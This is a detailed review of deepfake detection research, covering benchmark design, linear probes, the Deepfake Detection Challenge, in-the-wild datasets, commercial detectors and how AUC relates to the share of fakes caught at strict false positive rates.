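In *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025) looked for better ways to train these detectors. Their baseline version of DINOv2 had an average AUC of 0.993 on generators it had seen and 0.946 on the next group of generators. They raised the second figure to 0.974 by training longer and changing how they altered the training images.

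Some of this gain may be specific to the benchmark. The most effective way of altering the training images came from AI-GenBench's procedure for altering the test images, with up to three rounds of JPEG compression. Pictures on social media also go through repeated compression, but a detector in use would face a mix of alterations that nobody had specified in advance. The real photographs also come from the same four collections throughout, so the benchmark tests detectors on new generators but not on new sources of real images.

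### What simple probes can already do

Pagon and colleagues tested the benchmarks themselves with linear probes, and concluded from the probes' success that the benchmarks mostly reward a general understanding of images, video or speech.

The team used three general models, with V-JEPA2 for video, DINOv3 for faces and XLS-R for speech. Each model processes a file in a series of layers. The team averaged each layer's features into one list of numbers per file, then trained two kinds of linear probe on every layer. For video, the training fakes all came from Open-Sora. For faces, they trained on Celeb-DF v2 and tested on Celeb-DF++.

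| Benchmark | Measure | Best probe | Best specialised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGVDBench | AUC | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| Celeb-DF++ | AUC | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | EER | 4.78% | 4.04% |

The AIGVDBench probe outperformed eight of the ten leading detectors in the benchmark's paper, and the Celeb-DF++ probe outperformed seven of the eight in its comparison.

The speech probes were also tested on fakes from 84 English text-to-speech systems in MLAAD, a newer collection. The best probe flagged an average of 88.8% of each system's recordings, but the proportion ranged from 39.2% to 100% across systems. The test includes no real recordings, so it cannot measure false positives, and a program that flagged every file would score 100%.

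The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because the table gives their scores at the layer that did best on the test data. Someone choosing a layer without seeing the test results could have done much worse. On Celeb-DF++, one probe's AUC was 0.797 at layer 6 but only 0.483 at layer 11.

The probe may also have done well on the speech benchmark because of a shortcut rather than general understanding. The team cut or padded each recording to four seconds, which left the opening silence in place. The probe may have used that silence, as the networks tested by Müller and colleagues did.

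### Measuring how new a generator is

Pagon and colleagues then asked why the probes did well on some unfamiliar generators and badly on others. On AIGVDBench, the best probe had an AUC above 0.999 on SEINE and Pyramid-Flow but only 0.63 on Wan, 0.66 on Pika and 0.70 on Luma.

They compared groups of files using the Fréchet distance, which takes account of both the average features of a group and their spread. For groups with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, it is:

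d = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁) + tr(Σ₂) − 2 tr[(Σ₁Σ₂)^½]

A covariance matrix records how much the features vary and how they vary together, and tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If there is only one feature, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the formula becomes much simpler:

d = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

For each new generator, the team calculated a margin:

margin = distance to the real training files − distance to the nearest group of training fakes

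A positive margin means that the new fakes are closer to fakes the probe has already seen than to real files. Here is an invented example with one feature:

| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance to real | Distance to fake | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training files | 0 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Training fakes | 6 | 1 | – | – | – |
| New generator X | 5 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| New generator Y | 2 | 2 | 5 | 17 | −12 |

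X should be easy for the probe to detect and Y hard. On real benchmarks, generators with larger margins tended to be easier to detect. The rank correlation between margin and score is 1 when the generators have the same order on both. Its highest value across layers was 0.94 on AIGVDBench, 0.73 on Celeb-DF++ and 0.78 on MLAAD. At the layer where the Celeb-DF++ probe scored best, the correlation was only 0.27.

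Part of this relationship follows from the mathematics. If the real and fake training files have the same spread, the spread terms cancel and the margin of a new group *g* becomes:

‖μ_g − μ_real‖² − ‖μ_g − μ_fake‖² = 2 μ_g · (μ_fake − μ_real) + constant

This is a weighted sum of the group's average features, like the score of a linear probe. Two linear scores built from the same features and training files should often rank generators similarly. Pagon and colleagues accept that the shared features limit what the measure can explain, and they present it as a diagnostic rather than a theory of detection.

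An average score across 31 generators may reflect far fewer than 31 independent tests, because some generators resemble one another. A benchmark's builders could raise every detector's average by adding more generators that resemble Open-Sora. Still, a detector that works on generators similar to those in its training data will be useful if the generators people use next year also resemble earlier ones.

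### Does a successful probe discredit the benchmark?

Pagon and colleagues' inference depends on what general features contain. Cozzolino and colleagues showed with a probe that these features can include an actual trace of the generator. General models learn without labels for real and fake, but they may still encode noise, texture and other fine detail, because natural images contain it. Ojha and colleagues chose their version of CLIP partly because it divides images into small patches, which they expected to preserve such detail.

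There is also evidence that specialised training can add much more than it did in Pagon and colleagues' comparisons. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on FaceForensics++ and tested them on 14 other sets of face videos. They compared a plain linear probe with a version that also retrained the model's normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the model. These layers and the small classifier on top make up about 0.03% of the model's parameters. The complete method adds two training objectives that control how the features of real and fake images spread out. The table gives the average AUC over the 14 datasets.

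| General model | Linear probe | Normalisation layers retrained | Complete method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.760 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| Perception Encoder | 0.707 | 0.910 | 0.914 |
| DINOv3 | 0.749 | 0.913 | 0.916 |

Retraining a tiny part of the model raised the AUC by 0.14 to 0.20, so unmodified general features were far from enough on these datasets. However, the probes used only the model's final output, and Pagon and colleagues found that an earlier layer can work much better, so a better choice of layer might reduce the difference.

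Retraining all of CLIP helped on AI-GenBench, but on FaceForensics++ it made the model much worse, with an average AUC below 0.58. One likely reason is that FaceForensics++ is less varied. Its training set has only 720 real videos and four forgery methods, while AI-GenBench eventually provides 36 generators and photographs from four collections. A large model can memorise a narrow dataset, so freezing most of the model protects features that may be useful on other data.

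Pagon and colleagues recommend a linear probe as a routine check on new benchmarks. It doesn't take much compute and can show that a high score needs little specialised skill. To find out whether the probe is using a forensic trace, researchers would still have to change the suspected cue and measure the effect, as they did with compression and silence.

### Matched real and fake videos

Researchers can also remove many shortcuts from the training data without identifying them. If each fake is paired with the real video it was made from, both show the same room, lighting and clothing. None of these can predict the label, so the detector has to find something that the forgery changed.

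Yermakov and colleagues tested this by drawing 20 paired and 20 unpaired training sets from FaceForensics++. All 40 contained the same real videos and the same number of fakes. In the paired sets, every fake shared its background with one of the real videos. In the unpaired sets, none did. These are the AUCs for some of the 14 test datasets:

| Test dataset | Year | Unpaired training | Paired training |
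|---|---|---|---|
| DFDC | 2019 | 0.797 | 0.804 |
| Celeb-DF v2 | 2020 | 0.810 | 0.915 |
| DeepSpeak 1.1 | 2024 | 0.784 | 0.877 |
| Celeb-DF++ | 2025 | 0.802 | 0.883 |
| Average of all 14 | | 0.853 | 0.900 |

Training on paired data raised the average score on every dataset, though only slightly on DFDC. This result is stronger than it first appears because the unpaired sets contained a wider variety of scenes, which would normally help. Detectors trained on the unpaired sets also reached high scores on their own training data sooner, while their scores on other datasets began to fall.

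Yermakov and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts. They did not identify a specific cue that the unpaired detectors used, but the explanation fits the experiment well because they mainly changed whether the scene could predict the label. It also fits what Harraq and Aldwairi found on Celeb-DF, where detectors sometimes learned to treat a familiar scene as real.

Fully generated images are harder to pair with real ones because they have no original. The matched descriptions behind DF26 approximate this pairing, but a description leaves out most of what a camera records.

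### Can old training data prepare a detector for new fakes?

Yermakov and colleagues also compared detectors trained on three datasets: FaceForensics++ (2019), FFIW (2021) and DeepSpeak 2 (2025). The detector trained on DeepSpeak 2 did well on other videos from that dataset but poorly on several older datasets. The one trained on FaceForensics++ did as well or better on a wider range of datasets, including many recent ones. Yermakov and colleagues conclude that varied training data matters more than recent data, and that academic datasets have not become steadily harder.

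The scores of their DINOv3 detector, trained on FaceForensics++, partly support this. Its AUC was 0.856 on DFDC from 2019, 0.998 on DFDM from 2022 and 0.982 on IDForge from 2024. But its two lowest scores, 0.794 on DeepSpeak 2 and 0.835 on Celeb-DF++, were on the two datasets from 2025.

The team also had access to some newer fakes before the test. The validation videos in FaceForensics++ were too similar to the training videos to be useful for detecting overfitting, so the team built a validation set from four other datasets, including both versions of DeepSpeak and Celeb-DF++. This set contained none of the test videos, but the team could use it to choose settings that suited those kinds of fake. The other ten datasets are less affected by this problem, and the detector did well on most of them.

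Shykula and colleagues found that detectors trained on the older FaceForensics++ dataset did poorly on DF26, whose videos are entirely synthetic. Training on altered faces seems to help detectors much more with newly altered faces than with generated scenes.

*Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (Fontana, Diko and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 600 simulations in which small detectors were trained on six datasets in order of release, from 2018 to 2024. The detectors still recognised old fakes reasonably well, but their average AUC on datasets released after their training data was between 0.47 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The highest AUC on the next dataset in the sequence was 0.594. Fontana and colleagues propose that every generator leaves a unique signature that does not transfer, so no detector can generalise without new training.

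The experiment does not support such a broad claim. The detectors were small enough to run on phones, and the six datasets ranged from face swaps in video to fully generated pictures of everyday objects. More importantly, the last two datasets, COCOFake and CIFAKE, both contain images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The detectors had been trained on COCOFake before they were tested on CIFAKE, yet their AUC never exceeded 0.594. A signature unique to each generator cannot explain this failure, because both datasets contain images from the same generator. Differences in the images themselves, such as their size or subject, are a more likely cause.

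The results on AI-GenBench also contradict the hypothesis. Training on older fakes may even help detect newer ones. When Pellegrini and colleagues updated DINOv2 with only the latest four generators at each step, its average AUC on the next group was 0.917, compared with 0.946 when each update also included all the earlier generators. The second version also trained on more images in total, so the older fakes may not explain the whole difference.

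### Was the progress real?

High scores on fakes from the training generator or dataset were weak evidence that a detector could catch new fakes, so the claim that progress was illusory holds best for those tests. It holds less well for tests that keep the training data fixed and change the fakes. LipForensics, a 2021 detector, had an AUC of 0.824 on Celeb-DF v2 and 0.735 on DFDC. Yermakov and colleagues' CLIP detector averaged 0.946 and 0.864 on the same test sets over five runs. Both detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, so newer fakes in the training data cannot explain the gain.

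The detectors did become better at recognising unfamiliar forgeries, but much of the improvement probably came from general image models that other researchers had built for other purposes. This supports Pagon and colleagues' point that complicated forensic designs deserve less credit than their creators give them.

A detector with a better AUC can still miss many fakes. At a threshold that flags 1% of real videos, Yermakov and colleagues' DINOv3 detector caught 49.5% of the fakes on average, and only 16.4% of those in Celeb-DF++.

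The age of the test generators matters too. As *AIGI-26* (2026) points out, a benchmark's scores reflect the versions of generators that were available when its builders made it. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) therefore reports separate results for 14 generators released after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2, Sora 2 and Veo 3. This was after the release of Chameleon, the image collection that the team used to choose between versions of its detector, FOX. The average AUC of FOX was 0.934 on these 14 generators and 0.961 on all 33 in the test. Its average on the 19 older generators must have been:

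(33 × 0.961 − 14 × 0.934) / 19 = 0.981

FOX did slightly worse on the newer generators but still recognised most of their images. DINO-MAC, a competing detector trained on the same data, scored 0.958 on the older generators and 0.856 on the newer ones. A third detector, SPAI, did about equally well on both, with AUCs of 0.820 and 0.825. How quickly a detector becomes outdated evidently depends a good deal on its design.

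Without retraining, existing detectors have become worse at catching the AI-generated images that people share online. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested several detectors on 10,866 AI-generated images from posts with Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X add to misleading posts, and on comparison images from the same years. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of fakes caught fell for every detector, while the false positive rate stayed fairly stable. Ojha and colleagues' account of the "sink" predicts this pattern, because a detector that looks only for familiar traces will miss more fakes as generators change, without flagging more real photographs.

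## Hidden-data competitions and tests on media in circulation

A team that can see a benchmark's test files can tune its detector to them, even without meaning to. Competition organisers can prevent this by keeping the test files secret and running the submitted programs themselves. Other researchers have collected fakes that people had posted online, so the results do not depend on how a laboratory makes its fakes.

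### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ran from December 2019 to March 2020, used both secret files and videos from the internet. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company filmed 3,426 paid actors who had agreed to let software alter their faces. The dataset uses 960 of them. Most of the fakes were made with autoencoders, the design behind the popular face-swapping programs of the time.

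| Set | Clips | Share of fakes | People and sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | 83.9% | 486 actors |
| Public test | 4,000 | 50% | 214 other actors |
| Hidden test | 10,000 | 50% | Half staged clips with 260 new actors, half videos from the internet |

The organisers blurred, re-encoded or otherwise altered about 79% of the staged test clips. The hidden set included alterations missing from the public set, such as a filter that puts a dog's nose and ears on a face. The organisers also added the logos of deepfake YouTube channels to some real videos. A detector that had learned to treat such a logo as a sign of forgery would label these videos as fake.

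The contest drew 2,114 entrants and more than 35,000 models. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports 82.56% accuracy for the best model on the public test and 65.18% for a different model, by Selim Seferbekov, which won on the hidden test. Seferbekov's model had ranked fourth on the public test, and the next four finishers had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th, so the top three public models all fell out of the top five. Entrants could see their public scores during the contest, so some had probably tuned their models to the public test's 4,000 clips.

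The scores on the two halves of the hidden test point to a larger cause. The organisers ranked models by log loss, which punishes confident mistakes most. If *y* is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real clip, and *p* is the model's estimated probability that the clip is fake, then:

log loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The winner averaged a log loss of 0.198 on the staged clips and 0.661 on the internet videos. A program that answers 0.5 every time has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The winner therefore performed well on new actors and new alterations, but barely better than that program on the internet videos.

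The log loss also limits how accurate the winner can have been on the internet videos. With a threshold of 0.5, every wrong answer costs at least 0.693, so it got at most 0.198/0.693, or 28.6%, of the staged clips wrong and at least 71.4% right. If its accuracy on both halves together was 65.18%, its accuracy on the internet half was at most:

2 × 65.18% − 71.4% = 59.0%

Dolhansky and colleagues were more optimistic. The best AUC on the internet videos was 0.734, and they concluded that a detector trained only on their dataset can generalise to real deepfakes. An AUC of 0.734 is clearly better than guessing, but the winner's precision fell sharply as it caught more of the fakes. At a threshold that caught a tenth of the internet fakes, 98% of the videos it flagged were fake. At a threshold that caught nine tenths, only 54% were fake, which is little better than flagging every video. It evidently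 recognised a small group of fakes reliably and had trouble with the rest.

According to Fortune (2020), Facebook's researchers were also encouraged that models with good public scores tended to have good hidden scores. The correlation is weak evidence about the best models. About 40% of the submissions had a worse log loss than they would have had by always answering 0.5, so the correlation could largely reflect the difference between detectors that worked and those that didn't.

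None of the top models used sensor noise or other traces of how a camera forms a picture, so the contest did not test the classical forensic tools. Facebook later released the staged half of the hidden set as the dataset's official test set. A detector's score on that set therefore does not directly measure its performance on the internet videos, which were harder.

### How researchers label files from the internet

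Files from the internet don't come with reliable labels. The people who build a test from them have to work out which are fake, and their choices affect every score on the test.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) took its files from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a service that checked suspicious media. It contains 2,036 videos, 1,820 audio recordings and 1,975 images from 88 websites. Fakes make up 47% of the videos, 39% of the recordings and 61% of the images.

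The labellers first looked for an original source or a report by fact-checkers. If they found neither, they looked for signs of AI in the file. An image with at least three signs, such as malformed fingers or impossible words, counted as fake. They labelled a recording they could not trace as fake only if they heard something suspicious and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake.

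This last rule makes the audio test easier for commercial detectors, because the labellers did not count a cloned voice as fake if all of those detectors missed it and nobody could find its source. The team acknowledges that the rule may have made the audio set less challenging.

People generally submit files to TrueMedia.org because they have doubts about them, so the real files in its collection are likely to look more suspicious than most real files, and the fakes are ones that somebody suspected. The collection is a fair test for a service that checks disputed files, but not a representative sample of what people see online.

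The paper also sets a human standard of at least 90% accuracy, although nobody measured it directly. The leader of the labelling team rechecked about a tenth of the files and disagreed with the first label on 6.6% of the videos, 7.9% of the recordings and 9% of the images. Two people who follow the same rules can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't measure accuracy. The labellers could also search the web for the original, while most detectors receive only the file.

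*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on political media and defined a fake differently from *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. It took 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and alleged deepfakes that people had posted since 2018. Ten hired annotators judged each item by eye, and specialists in political deepfakes then checked the doubtful ones against fact-checking sites. Edited photographs, memes and cartoons all counted as fake. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* labels most Photoshop edits "unknown" and counts a photograph with an ordinary sticker pasted on it as real. The same picture could therefore be labelled fake in one test and real in the other, and a detector that gave it the same verdict in both would be marked wrong in one.

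The political test has very few authentic items. The paper lists 18 real images and 27 real videos, but its results imply 32 of each. One general-purpose AI model called everything fake and was right on 86.21% of the 232 images and 81.50% of the 173 videos, which corresponds to 200 fake images and 141 fake videos. With the listed totals, the same strategy would have scored 92% and 84%. On either count, high accuracy on this collection means little by itself.

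### Published detectors on circulating media

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* tested nine open-source detectors chosen before the experiments. The table gives their AUCs on the data from their original papers, on the new collection, and on part of the new collection after retraining on the rest.

| Medium | Detector | Original test data | *Deepfake-Eval-2024* | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
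| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | StyleFlow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Image | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The paper's summary reports that AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Other researchers often repeat these figures, which are easy to misread because they are relative falls. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that drops by 50% from a perfect score does no better than guessing. The video figure also doesn't match the table, even in the latest version. The three video detectors fell from an average AUC of 0.927 to 0.547, a drop of 41%.

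It is more informative to ask how much of each group's advantage over guessing disappeared:

share lost = (old AUC − new AUC) / (old AUC − 0.5)

This gives 89% for video, 97% for audio and 92% for images. The headline figures thus understate the failure and wrongly suggest that performance fell most for video detectors.

The detectors failed in different ways. NPR caught only 29% of the fake images and flagged 22% of the real ones. UFD, the CLIP-based detector by Ojha and colleagues, caught 99.9% of the fakes but also flagged 99% of the real images. NPR's misses fit the idea of the real class as a "sink", but UFD's false alarms do not. They may occur because real pictures online differ from the photographs in its training data. Lin and colleagues found that the frequency patterns of their real political images differed from those of real images in laboratory datasets. They attribute the difference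 partly to heavy compression and low resolution.

Their own tests gave slightly better results. Among 12 academic detectors trained on a recent, varied collection of faces, the best AUCs were 0.748 on images and 0.737 on videos. They also tested three detectors from a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. One, built to detect images made by GANs, classified 99.4% of the fake images and all of the fake videos as real. Another, trained on ProGAN images, did so for 81.5% of the fake images and 97.2% of the fake videos. These failures are unsurprising, because most of the political fakes appeared in 2023 and 2024, when newer kinds of generator were in wide use.

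Speech detectors had shown the same weakness earlier. *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (Müller, Czempin and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt 12 designs and trained them on ASVspoof 2019. The researchers then assembled In-the-Wild, a dataset with 20.7 hours of real speech and 17.2 hours of fake speech from 58 politicians and celebrities. For each fake, they looked for real speech by the same person with a similar style and background noise, so that a detector could not infer the label from the speaker or the setting. The table gives the EERs of five of the designs on whole recordings.

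| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| RawGAT-ST | 1.2% | 37.2% |
| RawPC | 3.1% | 45.7% |
| RawNet2 | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| LCNN | 6.4% | 65.6% |
| ResNet18 | 7.4% | 80.2% |

Müller and colleagues note that many detectors did no better than guessing, but some did much worse. ResNet18's EER of 80.2% means that it tended to rate real speech as more likely to be fake than fake speech, so reversing its answers would have cut the error to about 20%. It must have relied on some cue whose link to fake speech was reversed in the new recordings. The opening silence is such a cue, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Elabid and Arar found silence almost useless on its own for detecting fakes in the In-the-Wild dataset.

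The fakes in this test came from 219 clips whose makers openly presented them as deepfakes, such as one of Donald Trump reading *Star Wars*. This openness makes the labels unusually trustworthy, but the clips may differ from those a fraudster would make.

In-the-Wild has since become a standard benchmark itself. *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026), for example, uses it to represent real-world conditions. The speech in the dataset is now at least four years old, so a good score no longer shows that a detector can handle current voice cloning. Newer detectors, such as Elabid and Arar's classifier built on a large speech model, also do better on it.

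### Retraining on the new material

If detectors fail because their training data is unlike the media in circulation, training on circulating media should help. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* retrained its nine detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%. The audio detectors recovered most of their lost performance. GenConViT and FTCN improved considerably, but UFD still classified every image as fake. NPR's result is unclear, because the paper gives its AUC after retraining as 0.73 in one table and 0.55 in another.

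The training and test data come from the same dataset, so the result probably overstates what retraining would achieve in practice. Both sets share the same websites, year and labelling rules, and copies of a popular clip could appear in both. For audio, a detector might also learn to imitate the commercial detectors that helped to choose the labels. A test on fakes from 2025 would have better shown whether retraining prepares a detector for new material.

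The size of the training set alone does not explain the gains. Müller and colleagues took the version of RawNet2 that did best on In-the-Wild, with an EER of 33.9%, and retrained it on all of ASVspoof 2019, including the evaluation recordings. This added many new synthesis methods, but the EER fell only to 33.1%. All the recordings came from the same studio corpus, so the detector learned little from the added files about speech recorded elsewhere.

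Retraining also helped much more with some kinds of video than others. Before retraining, two of the detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models. Afterwards the gap was 5.4%, which suggests that their original training data had included too few such videos. But they remained 35.5% less accurate on videos in which something other than a face had changed, such as an object or the location. Most video detectors analyse only faces, so more training data can't help them detect forgeries elsewhere in the picture.

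### What compression, resizing and music do to traces

People rarely share a file exactly as a camera or generator produced it. Platforms shrink and recompress uploads, and users crop pictures, take screenshots and add background music to speech. These changes usually have ordinary purposes, but they can erase the faint traces that detectors need.

Recompression can erase a generator's trace by rounding JPEG coefficients to multiples of a step size. Suppose the trace changes one coefficient from 38 to 41. With a step of 2, the two values become 38 and 42 (if the software rounds 20.5 steps up to 21), so they still differ. With a step of 10, both become 40 and the trace is lost.

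Resizing blends neighbouring pixels. If a trace makes the brightness along a row alternate between 100 and 104, halving the width by averaging each pair of pixels gives 102 everywhere. A pattern that repeats every eight pixels may survive, but it will repeat every four after resizing, and a detector built for the original spacing could miss it.

Music adds sound at many of the same frequencies as the voice, which makes small irregularities in the voice harder to measure. It also covers any traces of synthesis in the pauses. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, the retrained audio detectors were 17.9% less accurate on clips with background music, and their miss rate was 26.1% higher. Clips with music may differ from the rest in other ways, so the music may not have caused all the extra errors.

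Experiments that alter the same files give more direct evidence. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* describes a 2025 test on more than 500,000 fake images that the researchers made with recent methods. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 0.60, and JPEG compression or image enhancement could lower the scores considerably. Sumsub, which hosts the test's code on its GitHub account, sells identity checks and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

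Miyachi and Uys later ran their company's detector on the same benchmark:

| Version of the images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.936 |
| JPEG-compressed | 0.855 |
| Reduced in size | 0.799 |
| Enhanced with GPEN | 0.996 |

Compression and shrinking removed useful information, as expected, but enhancement made the fakes easier to detect. GPEN restores faces with a generative network, so it probably added traces that this detector recognises. Other detectors on the benchmark did worse after enhancement, so the effect of an alteration depends on the cues a detector uses.

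Lin and colleagues found that further compression, blurring or rotation changed the AUC of most academic and government detectors by less than 10%. These small changes don't show that the detectors are robust. The political files had already passed through social media, where processing may have removed the most fragile traces. Many of the detectors also performed close to chance from the start, so their AUC had little room to fall.

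Some recent competitions have included processed media in their hidden test files. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025) describes a blind test with three tasks: untouched synthetic speech, speech that the organisers compressed or resampled, and "laundered" speech, which they processed specifically to hide its origin.

One team came second in all three tasks on the public leaderboard. Its paper, *Multilingual Dataset Integration Strategies for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), reports that on laundered speech, versions of its system that used a large pretrained speech model had a balanced accuracy of 0.48 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. Versions with a different model reached 0.54 to 0.64. An entry can therefore rank near the top of a competition and still be of little use against someone who tries to avoid detection.

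*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes a contest whose organisers tried to prevent entrants from tuning their detectors to the test. The 337 participants did not know how the organisers would degrade the files, and they had only 24 hours to run their detectors on the unlabelled test set. The organisers then scored the best entries on a further private set to check for overfitting.

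### Commercial detectors

Companies can update their detectors continually and train them on data that academic researchers don't have. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* tested 22 commercial models from seven providers, in the versions available in December 2024, on data the providers had not seen. The providers' contracts prohibited naming individual models, so readers cannot tell which product earned which score.

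| Medium | Best commercial accuracy | Best commercial AUC | Best accuracy of a retrained open detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Audio | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Image | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The image row is for the model listed as best in the paper's main table. A supplementary table lists another model with higher accuracy (0.86) but a slightly lower AUC (0.88). No commercial model reached 90% accuracy on any medium.

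The commercial models did far better than the open detectors did before retraining. After retraining, GenConViT reached an AUC of 0.82 on video, higher than the best commercial model. It had the advantage of training on the same collection, but the small differences between the retrained and commercial models on video and audio suggest, as the team also concludes, that the companies' lead came mainly from their data. The audio comparison is the least reliable, because the recordings were labeled partly with commercial detectors.

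Lin and colleagues named the products they tested in September 2025. The table shows five of the nine image services, along with a program that labels every image as fake.

| Image service | Accuracy | AUC | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 93.5% | 0.958 | 5.5% |
| Incode | 91.1% | 0.527 | 2.6% |
| Is It AI | 89.6% | 0.962 | 12.0% |
| AI or Not | 89.2% | 0.950 | 12.0% |
| Hive Moderation | 83.6% | 0.945 | 18.5% |
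| Always "fake" | 86.2% | 0.500 | 0% |

Accuracy can be badly misleading here. Incode had the second-highest accuracy, but its AUC was close to chance, so it probably did well by labeling almost everything fake. Its scores also cover only part of the collection, because it was designed for identity checks and rejected images without a large enough face.

The other four services in the table ranked the images well. The four services that the table omits had AUCs between 0.39 and 0.86, and all had accuracies below 65%. Lin and colleagues note that several companies in this market advertise accuracies above 98%.

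Results on video were worse. None of the three services beat the program that always answers "fake", and the best AUC was 0.780, for Hive Moderation. Hive missed 93 of the 141 fakes (66%) and was right on 77 of the 173 videos overall, so it must have caught 48 fakes and passed 29 of the 32 real videos. Lin and colleagues say that Hive tended to flag real videos, but their figures imply that it tended to pass fakes as real.

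General-purpose AI models did surprisingly well. GPT-5, which OpenAI did not build for forensics, had an AUC of 0.966 on the images and 0.853 on the videos, higher than any commercial detector. But political fakes are often famous, so the model may have drawn on news reports that a picture was false. Lin and colleagues suggest that access to online information helped the paid models. Such information helps when checking a viral picture, but it would not help with a new fake of a private person.

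In *VendorBench-100*, university researchers Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial services, seven general vision-language models and 24 open detectors on the same 100 images. They chose difficult images, including near-identical face swaps, stills from generated videos and real photographs edited with a phone's AI tools. Because 79 of the images are fake, a program that always answers "fake" would be 79% accurate. They therefore ranked the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives that program a score of 0.

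The commercial services had the best median score, followed by the general models and then the open detectors. The groups overlapped, and the best open detector ranked the images better than any general model did. Some detectors with a high AUC classified images poorly at their default threshold. The test is too small for fine distinctions, since one mistake on the 21 real images changes the false positive rate by almost five percentage points. Its scores also don't measure how often these services fail on ordinary pictures, because the team deliberately picked hard ones.

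Miyachi and Uys provide the most detailed 2026 figures for a single product, but they work for BitMind, which makes it. The detector's April 2026 version did slightly better on *Deepfake-Eval-2024* than the best commercial models in the original test. Those models' scores date from December 2024, so the comparison is between a newer detector and older ones, on fakes that were at least 15 months old by April 2026.

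They also tested successive versions on media from generators absent from an older version's training data. The AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 on images and from 0.864 to 0.936 on video. Later versions may have trained on some of those generators, so the gains are stronger evidence that regular updates help than that the product can recognise unfamiliar fakes. At a threshold that flags 1% of real videos, even the updated product caught only 24% of the fake videos in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*.

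## From a benchmark score to errors in use

BitMind's detector has an AUC of 0.822 on the videos in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, but it caught only 24% of the fakes at a 1% false positive rate. AUC is the average share of fakes caught across all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so rates below 1% get only a hundredth of the weight. A platform that handles millions of authentic files may have no use for a threshold with a false positive rate above 1%.

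### From AUC to the share of fakes caught

Suppose the scores of real files follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of fakes follow a curve of the same width with a mean of *d*. The difference between a random fake's score and a random real file's score then has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

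AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. At a threshold *t*, the two rates are:

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

share of fakes caught = Φ(d − t)

An AUC of 0.95 requires d / √2 = 1.645, so *d* is 2.326. The threshold that flags 1% of real files is also 2.326, which is the mean score of the fakes, so the detector catches half of them. To flag only 0.1% of real files, the threshold must rise to 3.090, and the detector then catches Φ(−0.764), or 22%, of the fakes.

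| AUC | Equal error rate | Fakes caught at a 1% false positive rate | Fakes caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 18% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 12% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 98% | 90% |

Detectors' scores need not follow bell curves in practice, and without that assumption AUC is a poor guide to how many fakes a detector catches at a strict threshold. Suppose one detector scores 90% of fakes above every real file and gives the other 10% the same distribution of scores as real files. Its AUC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and it catches about 90% of fakes at a 1% false positive rate. A second detector scores 5% of real files above every fake and the rest below every fake. Its AUC is also 0.95, but it catches no fakes at a 1% false positive rate.

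Miyachi and Uys published both measures for their product, which makes it possible to check the bell-curve formula:

| Test | AUC | Caught at 1%, by the formula | Caught at 1%, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Forensics, 21 image generators | 0.991 | 85% | 96% |
| *Deepfake-Eval-2024* images | 0.915 | 35% | 58% |
| Sumsub benchmark, all versions of the images | 0.872 | 24% | 53% |
| *Deepfake-Eval-2024* videos | 0.822 | 15% | 24% |

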